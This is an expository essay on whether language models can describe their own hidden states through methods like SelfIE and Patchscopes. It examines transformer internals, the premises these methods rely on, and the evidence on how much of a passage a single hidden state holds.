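# Summarising a hidden state: can language models put their own context representations into words?

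## How a language model holds a passage while it summarises it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every word or fragment that could come next, picking one and adding it to the text. To compute these probabilities, the model first turns the text into many long lists of numbers, called its internal states. A common tool for studying how a model represents its input is the probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen property from these numbers.

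Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) proposed in *SelfIE* that a language model could interpret its own internal states. A model given a passage followed by the words "Please summarize the previous passage" will summarise it. They proposed replacing the passage with one of the model's own internal states and making the same request. Whether the resulting words describe anything inside the model depends a good deal on how a model holds a passage.

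### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Take a passage of two sentences:

> Marta left the key under the blue pot. Her brother found it on Sunday and let himself in.

The request "Please summarize the previous passage:" follows the passage, and the model might write "Marta's brother got in with the key she had hidden."

The software first splits the text into a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The passage has about twenty tokens. For each one, the model looks up a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). At this stage, the vector for "it" reflects only the word itself and contains no information about a key.

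The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. (This is the transformer, the design behind most current language models.) Every layer does two things at every position. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms the result. Chen and colleagues write the procedure as

$$h^{0} = Ex$$

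$$\hat{h}^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}$$

$$h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{h}^{\ell}) + \hat{h}^{\ell}$$

where *x* is the text, *E* the table of embeddings, MSA the attention step and ℓ the number of the layer. The plus signs are important. Neither step replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at a position the residual stream, and it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer adds remains available to the layers above unless one of them actively removes it.

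A hidden state is the residual stream at one position after one layer. Chen and colleagues call it a "hidden embedding", and other authors call it an "activation". A model with 36 layers computes about 720 hidden states for Marta's twenty tokens. A model's context representation is the full set of hidden states it has built from the text it has read so far.

After the final layer, a matrix turns the hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token. In the example, the last position is the colon at the end of the request, so the model predicts the first word of the summary from the colon's hidden state. The colon's embedding contains nothing about Marta. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers, which can use only the current token and so can learn little more than which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For the model to produce a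 summary, information about the story has to reach the colon's hidden state from other positions.

Attention brings it there. Each layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. When a head updates position *t*, it computes a query vector from the stream at *t*, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at each position *i* up to and including *t*. The better the query matches a key, the more weight the head gives that position:

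$$a_{ti} = \mathrm{softmax}_{i \le t}\left(\frac{q_t^{\top} k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors, the weights *a* add up to one, and the head adds its output *o* to the stream at *t*. At "it", a head might put most of its weight on "key" and so add information about a key to the stream at that position. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running vertically through the layers and attention as running horizontally across the positions.

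Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "pot" does not depend on the brother, who has not yet appeared, or on the request, which comes after the passage. The state would be the same if the request were for a translation or a count of the adjectives. The model therefore builds its representation of the passage without any information about the request, and draws the summary from that representation afterwards.

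Depth also limits which hidden states the summary can use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an attention head in a given layer can draw only on the streams of earlier tokens at that same depth. The passage's top-layer hidden states therefore play no part in the summary, because no attention step comes after them. The model can use each one only to predict the next token of the passage.

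### From a passage to a hidden state

By the time the model reaches the colon, the passage is available to it as hidden states, and the model reads these to write its summary. This gives the proposal in *SelfIE* a rationale. If a model can condense a passage that it holds as hidden states, perhaps it can also condense a hidden state that someone puts in the passage's place. Chen and colleagues offer this motivation in a single sentence and rely on their experiments for the rest. The inference rests on five premises.

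1. A model makes its summaries from hidden states.
2. One hidden state contains enough of the passage to summarise. The state at the final full stop, say, would have to hold Marta, the key and the brother together.
3. A model can still read that state after someone has moved it to another prompt, another position and another layer. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the additive residual stream gives the different layers a "unified representation", which would make such a move harmless.
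4. The words that come out are due to the state. Chen and colleagues themselves raise the case of a state that yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The state might contain all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from the model's habit of continuing whatever it has begun. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, who arrived at a similar method in parallel, likewise warn that the computation after the move can add information that the state never held.
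5. The words report the model's own representation, and not only its input. A perfectly accurate summary of the state might be one that anybody could have written from the passage, without looking inside the model at all.

A hidden state might contain the whole passage, but in a form the model can read only at the state's original position. Or the model might be able to read only part of the state and invent the rest.

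The model has much less to read when a single hidden state replaces the passage. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) gives figures for Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. For every token, each layer keeps eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. That makes 73,728 numbers per token, or roughly one and a half million for Marta's twenty tokens, and the positions that write the summary can read all of them. A single hidden state contains a few thousand. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model computes all those keys and values from the same few streams and much of their content must be redundant. Still, in the ordinary case the model reads many states, each in its own place and at the depth where it arose, and the substitution removes all of that.

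### The case for the first premise

Premise 1 is the least disputed of the five because it follows from the model's architecture. Normalisation (a rescaling of the vector before each step) and the MLPs act on each position separately, so only attention can carry information from one position to another. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *Sightline* and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-verification system. They showed that a very small change to the embeddings of any stretch of the prompt has no first-order effect on the hidden state at a later position unless a chain of attention links leads from that stretch to that position.

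Commercial prompt caching relies on the same fact. OpenAI's documentation describes a cache that saves the keys and values of a prompt's opening, "not the tokens themselves". When another request begins with the same text, the model can continue from the saved states without processing that text again. Zhang ran a small test on Qwen3-4B. The model continued once from a document's saved keys and values and once from the document itself, and the two continuations agreed on all 24 tokens. When Zhang stored the same kind of states at a lower precision of eight bits per number, the output stayed fluent and on topic but matched the original for only 16 of 32 tokens. One short run of each kind proves little, but causal attention guarantees the first result, and the second is expected if the words depend on the stored numbers. *KVLink* (2025) includes a summarisation task in which precomputed states,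 in segments of 100 tokens, replace the source document.

Experiments that block attention support the same conclusion. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and identified the attention heads that retrieve relevant material from a long context. Switching these heads off cut the score on one test of question answering over long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, while switching off randomly chosen heads cut it only to 32.2%. There is less evidence on summarising itself. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, notes that most work of this kind has looked at other tasks. The paper reports that 62% of attention heads in the models studied became more selective after fine-tuning for summarisation, which is consistent with this account but does not test it.

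Information from a passage may, however, reach the summary indirectly, through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which also studied models that handle both images and text, blocked the answer position from attending to the question. The question's content still reached the answer position, because the tokens in between had copied it into their own hidden states in the early layers, and the answer position could attend to those. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that models describing a picture relied more heavily on an indirect route. When the words of the description could not attend to the picture, they still described part of it, using information from the tokens of the user's query. When the query tokens could not attend to the picture, the description failed completely, even though the words of the description still could.

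In the example, the words "Please summarize the previous passage" probably serve as such relays, and the full stops inside the passage may too. How much travels by relay will vary. Xu and colleagues estimate that in Qwen3-8B the direct route carries a median of 71% of the effect that a stretch of prompt has on the output. Relays, if anything, help the argument in *SelfIE*, because a position that has gathered material from twenty others is the kind of place where premise 2 would have to hold.

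Information from the passage can also reach later parts of the summary through the summary's own words, because each word goes back into the model as input. Once the model has written "brother", later positions can attend to the word there. But the model must first have got the word from the passage through attention, unless it guessed the word or drew on its training. A model summarising the opening of a famous novel, for example, may already know the plot. Premise 1 concerns only how information travels from the passage, so it can hold even if much of the summary comes from elsewhere.

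A summary's sources cannot be reliably read off the attention weights. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can put nearly all its weight on a position and contribute nothing to the model's output, because the head may transform the value there to zero or another head may cancel its contribution. They also prove that a head's weight on a position can be vanishingly small for the recorded input even though different content there would have flipped the model's output. The second case looks rare in practice. Each of 11,746 stretches of prompt that Qwen3-8B used received a weight of at least 0.01 from at least eleven heads.

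Hybrid models are an exception to the claim that attention is the only route from the passage to the summary. They replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running state forward from token to token, and Xu and colleagues show that a token can alter this state without any later position attending to it. Premise 1 still holds for these models, because the passage reaches the summary only through internal states computed while the model was reading.

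### Three things "recover" can mean

Researchers often say that a method "recovers" the passage, or the information, from a hidden state. Their prompts show that the word covers at least three achievements. Chen and colleagues prompt the model with "Please repeat the previous message", ask it for a summary, and, in a test, have it choose between two possible conditions of an object in a text-based game. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a pattern that makes the model copy a token, and they also put the hidden state in place of X in the prompts "Tell me facts about X" and "The capital of X is".

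Reproducing Marta's passage means returning it word for word, including the blue pot and the Sunday. Stating its gist means saying that her brother got in with a hidden key, and can leave out the pot. Answering a question about it may require even less information. "Was the key under a pot or a mat?" has two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time. Anyone who has the full text can work out the gist and answer the question, but doing either correctly doesn't show that they have the full text. A correct answer of "pot", for example, is no evidence that the hidden state contains anything about the brother.

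When a model answers a question about a hidden state, part of the answer may come from the model's own knowledge. If the hidden state comes from the word "France" and the model completes "The capital of X is" with "Paris", the state need only have identified the country. The question can therefore test whether the state identifies France, but it is a poor test of whether the state contains Paris.

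Gist is the sense that matters most for *SelfIE* and the hardest to score, because a passage has many acceptable summaries and a vague one is seldom wrong. "Somebody enters a house" is true of Marta's passage and of thousands of others. Anyone who tests for gist has to check whether the summary fits this passage better than it fits other passages.

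## Replacing the passage with a hidden state

SelfIE runs the same model twice and needs no training. In the first run, the model reads a text, and the experimenter saves one of the hidden states it computes. In the second run, the model reads a short prompt that refers to a message, and the experimenter puts the saved state where the message should be.

### The procedure

Chen and colleagues mostly use LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. With Marta's passage the steps would be these.

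1. Run the source prompt, which is the text whose representation is of interest. The model reads the passage as usual. The experimenter chooses a layer ℓ\* and a position *i*\*, say layer 40 and the final full stop, and copies the hidden state found there.
2. Write an interpretation prompt. It contains a placeholder token, [X], at position *s*, and some words that treat the placeholder as a message, such as "Please repeat the previous message".
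3. Run the interpretation prompt through its first *k* layers. Up to this point the model processes [X] like any other token.
4. Overwrite the placeholder's state after layer *k*, the insertion layer, with the saved one:

$$\bar{h}^{\,k}_{s} \leftarrow h^{\ell^*}_{i^*}$$

5. Run the remaining layers, take the next token, add it to the text, and go back to step 3. The experimenter makes the same replacement on every pass until the description is complete.

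The bar marks states of the second run. The interpretation prompt doesn't mention Marta, so any information about her enters the second run at step 4. If the description includes the word "brother", it came either from the inserted state or from the model's guesswork.

By default, the user's turn in the interpretation prompt contains only the placeholder, repeated five times, and the model's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". All five placeholders receive the same vector, and *k* is 3. The user's turn doesn't request a summary, but the model only has to continue a reply that begins by offering one, so it has little opportunity to object that there is no message.

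Researchers can ask a different question about the same vector by changing the opening of the reply. In the text-game test, the reply begins with a promise to choose strictly between the two conditions. To find out which fact a state encodes, Chen and colleagues begin it with "Sure, the [category] mentioned in the message is:". A probe would need new training data for each question.

### Why a state might be readable at another layer

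Layer 4 normally receives states that three layers have processed. In the example, it receives one that forty layers have processed, and layers 4 to 40 then process it a second time. The procedure can succeed only if the early layers can handle such a state.

Chen and colleagues' reason for expecting this is the additive residual stream. Because the final state is a sum, the output matrix *P*, which turns it into scores for the next token, acts separately on the embedding and on what the attention step (*a*) and the MLP (*m*) of each layer have added:

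$$P h^{L}_i = P h^{0}_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(P a^{\ell}_i + P m^{\ell}_i\right)$$

Ignoring the normalisation before the last step, the same matrix *P* applies to the outputs of layer 3 and layer 40. This favours a common format across layers. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the layers share such a format, and that a state can therefore move from one layer to another and remain readable.

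Chen and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the equation doesn't establish it, because it would hold for any additions, including ones in directions that layer 4 never received during training and doesn't use. They cite their experiments as support, chiefly the text-game test, in which SelfIE did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples. That result would show that some information survives the move, but not that the layers share one format.

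Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested the idea more directly by skipping layers or switching neighbouring ones in Llama 2 models without retraining them, so that layer 6 might receive the output of layer 4. The models still worked fairly well when the changes were in the middle of the stack, but not when they were at the bottom, where skipping a layer was catastrophic. The similarity of hidden states followed the same pattern. In the 40-layer 13B model, the states fell into groups consisting of the first layer, the next three, the long middle stretch, and the last one or two. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers seem to share a representation space and that the outer layers have their own.

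This supports the hypothesis for the middle layers. However, SelfIE inserts the state at layer 3, which would still be in the early group in the 13B model and probably is in the 70B model too. A state from layer 40 therefore enters where the evidence for a shared format is weakest. It may survive there, since the early layers add to the vector without replacing it, and much of it should still be present when it reaches the middle layers. But Sun and colleagues changed the path through the layers for all positions at once, so their results don't cover SelfIE's case, where one state from a deep layer sits among neighbours that have passed through only three layers.

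Similarity between states is also limited evidence that layers are interchangeable. *No Free Swap* (2026) points out that adjacent middle layers aren't interchangeable just because the usual similarity scores for them are close to the maximum. Sun and colleagues likewise found that performance collapsed when they replaced the middle layers with copies of the central one, and they attribute this to the repeated layer pushing the states out of the shared space. The second pass through layers 4 to 40 in SelfIE is a milder kind of repetition, since the layers still run in order, but it too produces states unlike those of an ordinary run.

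The explanation depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, inserted vectors at layer 2 of small models and asked for the meaning of the word "X". Their vectors came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks hidden states down into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. When the inserted vector was too short, the model gave contradictory explanations. When it was too long, the explanations were empty, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best length differed from one direction to another.

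Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give an example that they say they picked for effect. One direction was active on code that responds to events, such as clicks. At one length, the model described it as a small hill or mound of earth, at twice that length as a device that detects and reports an event, and at three times as a formal meeting. An SAE direction has no natural length, so the experimenter must choose one. SelfIE keeps the hidden state's own length, which suited the layer the state came from but may not suit layer 3.

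Pepper and colleagues also measured how much a simple correction helps. They left the model unchanged and trained only a small transformation of the inserted vector. The vectors were SAE directions from layer 19 of an 8B Llama model, and each replaced the placeholder's embedding. With no correction, the model's loss on known descriptions was 4.83 (lower is better). Multiplying every vector by the same learned factor reduced it only to 4.54. Adding one fixed vector to every input reduced it to 1.79, and the best transformation they tried reduced it to 1.62. The fixed vector accounts for about 85% of the gain.

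This may support the hypothesis, since it suggests that the formats differ mainly by a constant shift, but the fixed vector also affects what kind of answer the model gives. When Pepper and colleagues trained on descriptions in capital letters, the model answered in capitals, which they attribute to the fixed vector. Some of the improvement must come from telling the model what sort of description to write, and the loss doesn't separate this from making the vector easier to read. For untrained SelfIE, the results suggest that a state moved between layers often remains partly readable, and that the description can change a good deal for reasons unrelated to the state's contents.

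### Patchscopes, the general form

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe SelfIE's kind of experiment in more general terms. Once the experimenter has a hidden state to study, five choices remain: the interpretation prompt, the position in it that receives the state, a mapping *f* applied to the state on the way, the model that reads the result, and the insertion layer. The replacement becomes

$$\bar{h}^{\,k}_{s} \leftarrow f\!\left(h^{\ell^*}_{i^*}\right)$$

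The verbaliser is the model that reads the hidden state and describes it. It may be a copy of the model under study or a different model. A different model's vectors may have another length or format, in which case *f* has to convert the state to match. SelfIE uses the same model and leaves the state unchanged.

The scheme also covers older methods such as the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate state directly by the output matrix to see which token it makes most likely. This amounts to inserting the state after the last layer. No attention step follows, so the interpretation prompt has no effect. SelfIE inserts the state near the bottom of the model, which leaves 77 layers in which the prompt and the state can interact.

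Ghandeharioun and colleagues use several prompts, and two of them make a useful comparison with the request for a summary.

| Choice | SelfIE summary | Patchscopes repetition | Patchscopes description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation prompt | placeholders, then "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" | "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2; ..." | "Syria: Country in the Middle East, ..., x" |
| Position | all five placeholders | the last token | the last token, "x" |
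| Mapping | none | none | none |
| Verbaliser | same model | same model | same model |
| Insertion layer | 3 | same as the source layer | same as the source layer |

The repetition prompt consists of up to ten random tokens, most followed by an arrow and a copy of the same token. A model that continues the pattern will produce whatever token the inserted state most resembles or predicts. The prompt doesn't mention a message or a meaning, and the answer is a single token, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues can check against the model's prediction in the original run.

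The description prompt lists three well-known names, each with a short definition, and then puts the hidden state in place of a fourth. The examples show the form of the answer, but the model has to supply a whole phrase. A request for a summary leaves more to the model, because it doesn't specify the answer's length or subject. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left for future work the question of whether instructions or examples make better prompts.

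Their warning about information added after the move applies to the whole framework. Moving the state to a new prompt keeps out anything more from the source prompt, but the later layers can still add information from the model's own memory. A successful experiment therefore shows only that the verbaliser can produce a piece of information when it starts from the state.

In one example, they took the state for "Diana, Princess of Wales" from layer 6 of Vicuna 13B, another open chat model, and the description gave her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work. As with France and its capital, the state need only have identified her, because the model could supply the rest from memory. The model has no memory of Marta, so a correct detail about her brother would be better evidence that the state held that detail. Even then, the model can guess from what usually happens in stories about keys.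 *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong et al., 2026) reports that familiar word associations can override information from the context that the inserted state does contain. The later layers can therefore keep correct information out of the answer, as well as add information that the state lacked.

### One vector in place of a passage

Suppose the passage is 200 tokens long and the model has 80 layers. When the model summarises the passage in the ordinary way, it first computes 200 × 80 = 16,000 hidden states. The token positions in the summary can attend to all of these except the 200 from the top layer.

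Under SelfIE's defaults, one of the 16,000 hidden states replaces the whole passage. It appears at five positions, which the attention steps of layers 4 to 80 read, for a total of 5 × 77 = 385 states. These all come from the same vector, which the layers can rework from one step to the next, but the layers receive nothing else from the source prompt.

Many of the 16,000 states overlap in content, but replacing them with one vector also removes their arrangement. With the full passage, each part of the story has its own position. The queries change as the summary proceeds, so an attention head that has just put its weight on "key" can put it on "brother" next. With a single vector, the head can't choose between positions. It computes one value from the inserted state with a fixed matrix, and a different query can only change how much of that value it uses. Other heads compute other values,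 so the model can still extract several things from the vector, but it can't look up Marta's brother by attending to the position where the passage mentioned him.

Repeating the vector does not restore those places. Consider the first attention step after the insertion. All five placeholders have the same value *v* there, so whatever weights a head gives them, it receives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} a_j v = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{5} a_j\right) v$$

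Repeating the placeholder can strengthen the signal but cannot vary it. If a single placeholder would have received 10% of a head's attention, five equally good matches would receive about 36% between them (5 parts in 14 instead of 1 in 10). The five states become slightly different in later layers because each position can attend to the copies before it. These differences come from the interpretation prompt and add no information about the passage.

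A method can insert more than one state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) contrasts SelfIE and Patchscopes, which both move the state of a single token, with a trained method that moves the states of all the tokens at one layer. For the 200-token passage, the trained method would supply 200 vectors in their original order. These would be much closer to the passage than a single vector, though they would still leave out the states from the other 79 layers.

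### What attention reads at the placeholder

The replacement takes effect only after layer *k*. With *k* = 3, any later word that attends to position *s* in layers 1, 2 or 3 still takes in information about the placeholder token [X]. From layer 4 upwards, attention to *s* uses the inserted state instead, but the replacement does not remove the information about [X] that later words have already added to their own streams.

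Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. They took states for "Paris Hilton" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, inserting each at the layer it came from. Over the first six layers, the descriptions moved from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain and then to the socialite. From layer 7 onwards, the model described the placeholder instead, with answers such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". The words after the placeholder had by then attended to a letter x for six or more layers.

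A commenter on Kharlapenko and colleagues' post reported something similar. With "X" as the placeholder, explanations drifted towards letters of the alphabet, and they improved when the commenter used a token reserved for undecipherable text. This was an informal trial on a few examples, but the result is what we would expect from the mechanism. The problem does not arise when the state goes into the last position of the prompt and the experimenter wants only the next token, because no later position has attended to the placeholder.

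Inserting the state at the embedding, before the first layer, removes the contamination. Pepper and colleagues do this, and they note that their choice of a meaningless placeholder then makes no difference. But this moves a state from layer 40 as far as possible from its original depth, so it relies most heavily on the layers sharing a format. Inserting the state at layer 40 would avoid the mismatch but leave forty layers of contamination. SelfIE compromises by inserting the state at layer 3, close to the embedding.

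In Chen and colleagues' text-game test, inserting the state before layer 20 generally gave better answers than inserting it later. They suggest that a state inserted late has too few layers left to reach the position where the model generates the answer. Contamination would cause the same decline, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why ask for a summary

Suppose the state at Marta's final full stop still represents an entry with a key but no longer represents the colour of the pot. The model could then summarise the message but not repeat it correctly. A hidden state plausibly keeps the gist of a passage better than its wording, though this needs separate evidence. If it does, a summary requires roughly the information that the state can provide.

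Kharlapenko and colleagues observed a difference of this kind between two prompts. One SAE direction responded mainly to the word "compile". When they asked what it meant, the model explained the idea of compiling but did not name the word. Another direction responded to words that begin with "Char". Asking for its meaning produced definitions such as that of a gift, apparently by way of "charity", which did not show that the words shared their opening letters. When they asked the model to repeat "X" exactly as written, it sometimes recovered those letters. A description of meaning can therefore be reasonable and still miss what the vector specifically represents.

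Repetition and explanation also fail in different ways. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a failed repetition was usually easy to recognise, because the model produced a blank or copied the word "repeat" from the prompt. A failed explanation was harder to recognise because it was still a fluent definition, such as "a small hill or mound of earth" for a vector that had to do with computer code.

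The wording of SelfIE's prompt makes the model more likely to write a fluent summary that the hidden state doesn't support. "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" implies that there is a message with enough content to summarise. In the text a model learns from, such a phrase nearly always comes before a summary, and hardly ever before a remark that the message was missing. If the inserted state contains only the idea of a key, the model is still likely to write a full sentence about somebody who wants a key or has lost one. The model would have supplied everything in that sentence except the key. Chen and colleagues address this by scoring how much each word's probability depends on the inserted state.

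The question "What is the meaning of X?" also presupposes that X has a meaning. Pepper and colleagues applied their trained transformation to a vector of zeros, which has no content to interpret. The model produced generic descriptions of the kind used in training.

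## How much of a passage a single hidden state contains

Premise 2 is that one hidden state contains enough of a passage to summarise. Evidence for it has to show that a vector of this size could hold a passage (capacity), that the states a model forms in ordinary reading do hold it (content), and that the model draws on that content when it computes its output (use). Use matters because SelfIE relies on the model's own layers to read the state, and information those layers don't use in an ordinary run is less likely to appear in a summary.

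### Capacity

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can produce from one vector. They kept the model's weights fixed, put a single trainable vector *m* in front of a text, where the first token's embedding would normally go, and adjusted its numbers step by step to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\left(t_i \mid m, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\right)$$

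Here the *t* are the tokens of the text and *p* is the probability the model gives to each. The optimisation starts afresh for every text, so every text gets its own vector. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as stored if the model, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens, predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. They report the longest texts that passed:

| Model | Tokens from books | Tokens of random words |
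|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Capacity doesn't depend only on model size, since Pythia-2.8B reached only 128 tokens. Fan fiction published after the models' training gave almost the same figures as the books, so the models weren't simply reproducing memorised books.

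A vector can hold more book text than random words because the model can predict much of ordinary prose without help. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector accounted for about 1,094 correct tokens of book text on average, and the model would have predicted the other correct tokens without it. The difference between books and random words nearly disappears when measured in bits, as the vector removed about 4,870 bits of the model's uncertainty about book text and about 4,540 bits for random words. A text fits in the vector if the model's total uncertainty about it is below a limit that is roughly constant for each model.

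Capacity is therefore no obstacle to premise 2, since even the smallest of these models could store four times Marta's twenty tokens. The result also shows that an unmodified model can write out a long text from a single vector, which is encouraging for reading hidden states.

A vector fitted to a passage differs from a hidden state formed by reading it. The optimiser has the finished text and can search for any vector that makes the model write it, so the result is closer to an instruction for producing the text than to a record of it. A hidden state comes from a single pass through layers that must handle every text and were trained to predict tokens. That training gave little incentive to pack a whole passage into one position, because later positions could attend to all the earlier ones. The fitted vector may also be unlike anything the model computes on its own, and Kuratov and colleagues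 say that the nature of these vectors remains largely unclear.

Producing such a vector by reading the text is harder. Encoders trained specifically to compress text can typically compress no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss, and an ordinary language model has had no such training.

### Distinct states and readable states

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) present what looks like a much stronger result about ordinary hidden states. They prove that different prompts almost surely give a model different hidden states at the last token. A function that never maps two inputs to the same output is called injective, and its output identifies its input. If only Marta's passage can produce the state at its final full stop, then in one sense that state contains the whole passage, including the blue pot.

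The proof begins with two different prompts, *s* and *s′*, and treats the distance between their last-token states *r* as a function of the model's parameters θ:

$$h(\theta) = \left\lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \right\rVert^2$$

If the activation functions are smooth enough, every operation in a transformer is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of θ for which the two states differ, so *h* isn't zero everywhere. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once. They also show that training preserves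 this property, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of parameter space with volume onto one without.

This matches their experiments, in which no two of 100,000 prompts (about five billion pairs) had the same last-token state in any model or layer they tested.

An algorithm called SIPIT also recovers prompts in practice. It needs the model and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens there until the model reproduces the saved state. It then keeps that token and tries tokens at the second position, and so on to the end. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

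SelfIE works from a single hidden state. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a search with all twenty states of a twenty-token text can go one position at a time and try at most a million candidates. With only the last state, the same kind of search would have to try whole texts, and there are about 10⁹⁴ of them. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the text can in principle be recovered from the last state, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

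Even an efficient method of this kind wouldn't make the state readable by another forward pass. SIPIT guesses a token, runs the model on the guess and compares the result with the saved state. SelfIE has no candidates to compare, so the model's later layers have to turn the vector directly into words, using weights that weren't trained to reverse the computation. Two passages that differ only in the colour of the pot will have different states at the final full stop, but the difference may be tiny, or lie in a direction that the later layers don't respond to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the states of any two of the 100,000 prompts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.129 in the middle of the model. Those distances are far too large to be rounding error, but they don't show whether the model treats the two states differently.

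The theorem also applies to an untrained network with random weights. Its last state identifies the prompt as surely as a trained model's does, but nobody would expect the network to summarise anything. Injectivity is therefore not enough to make a summary possible.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing. That is true in their sense of information, but premise 2 needs a stronger one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws a useful distinction here. Language models are not invertible as functions on arbitrary vectors, they are all invertible if only real text counts as input, and it is a further question whether anyone can find a function that does the inverting in practice. An untrained verbaliser has to be such a function, or at least an approximate one that returns the gist. (A trained verbaliser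 might learn to reconstruct the text, which is a rival explanation of its success.)

### What researchers have found in ordinary states

Probes gave early evidence that hidden states contain more than the current word. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5 on texts that describe a changing situation. In some texts, somebody drains, pours and mixes coloured liquids in a row of beakers. Others came from TextWorld, the platform for text-based games that Chen and colleagues later used to test SelfIE. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which statements about each object were true at the end, which the text often didn't state directly. For example, the probe had to predict whether a chest was empty after somebody had taken the key out of it.

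| Whose answer | Beakers: each object | Beakers: whole situation | TextWorld: each object | TextWorld: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The probe's scores for single objects are less impressive when compared with guessing that nothing changed. Recovering the whole situation is closer to what a summary needs, and the probe did much better than the guess on this measure but was still often wrong.

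These figures don't transfer directly to SelfIE. The probe usually worked from an average of several states, so its success isn't evidence that any single state contains the same information. BART and T5 also read their input in both directions. Li and colleagues recovered a beaker's final contents from the words that described it at the start, which is possible only because those words can attend to the instructions that follow. In the models that SelfIE uses, each word can attend only to itself and earlier words.

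A successful probe shows that a simple rule, learned from labelled examples, connects the states with one property chosen by the experimenter. The comparison with an untrained network matters because a classifier can do fairly well from the words alone. Even with that control, the probe doesn't show that the model uses the property, or that the model could name it without being told what to look for. To test whether Marta's final state contains the brother, a probe would have to be trained on many passages with and without brothers. It would then detect only whether there was a brother, and would reveal nothing about the key. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, since the information may be there in a form that a linear rule can't pick out.

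The method in *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is closer to SelfIE. They took a single state from GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt at the same layer, and checked whether the model would continue as it had in the original text. For example, a state taken from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" should lead to "New York City". With the best prompt, which consisted of ten vectors trained for the purpose, the model predicted the token after next correctly in over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for guessing from the preceding token alone. Four prompts in plain English, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", did far worse. When the state came from a lower-case word at layer 14, for example, the trained prompt was right 51.9% of the time and the plain English ones 19.2%.

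So a state can contain information that an ordinary request, such as SelfIE's request for a summary, doesn't bring out. The 48% is also somewhat inflated, because Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and the model could see the tokens in between. When it predicted "York", for example, it had already seen "New". They looked no more than four tokens ahead.

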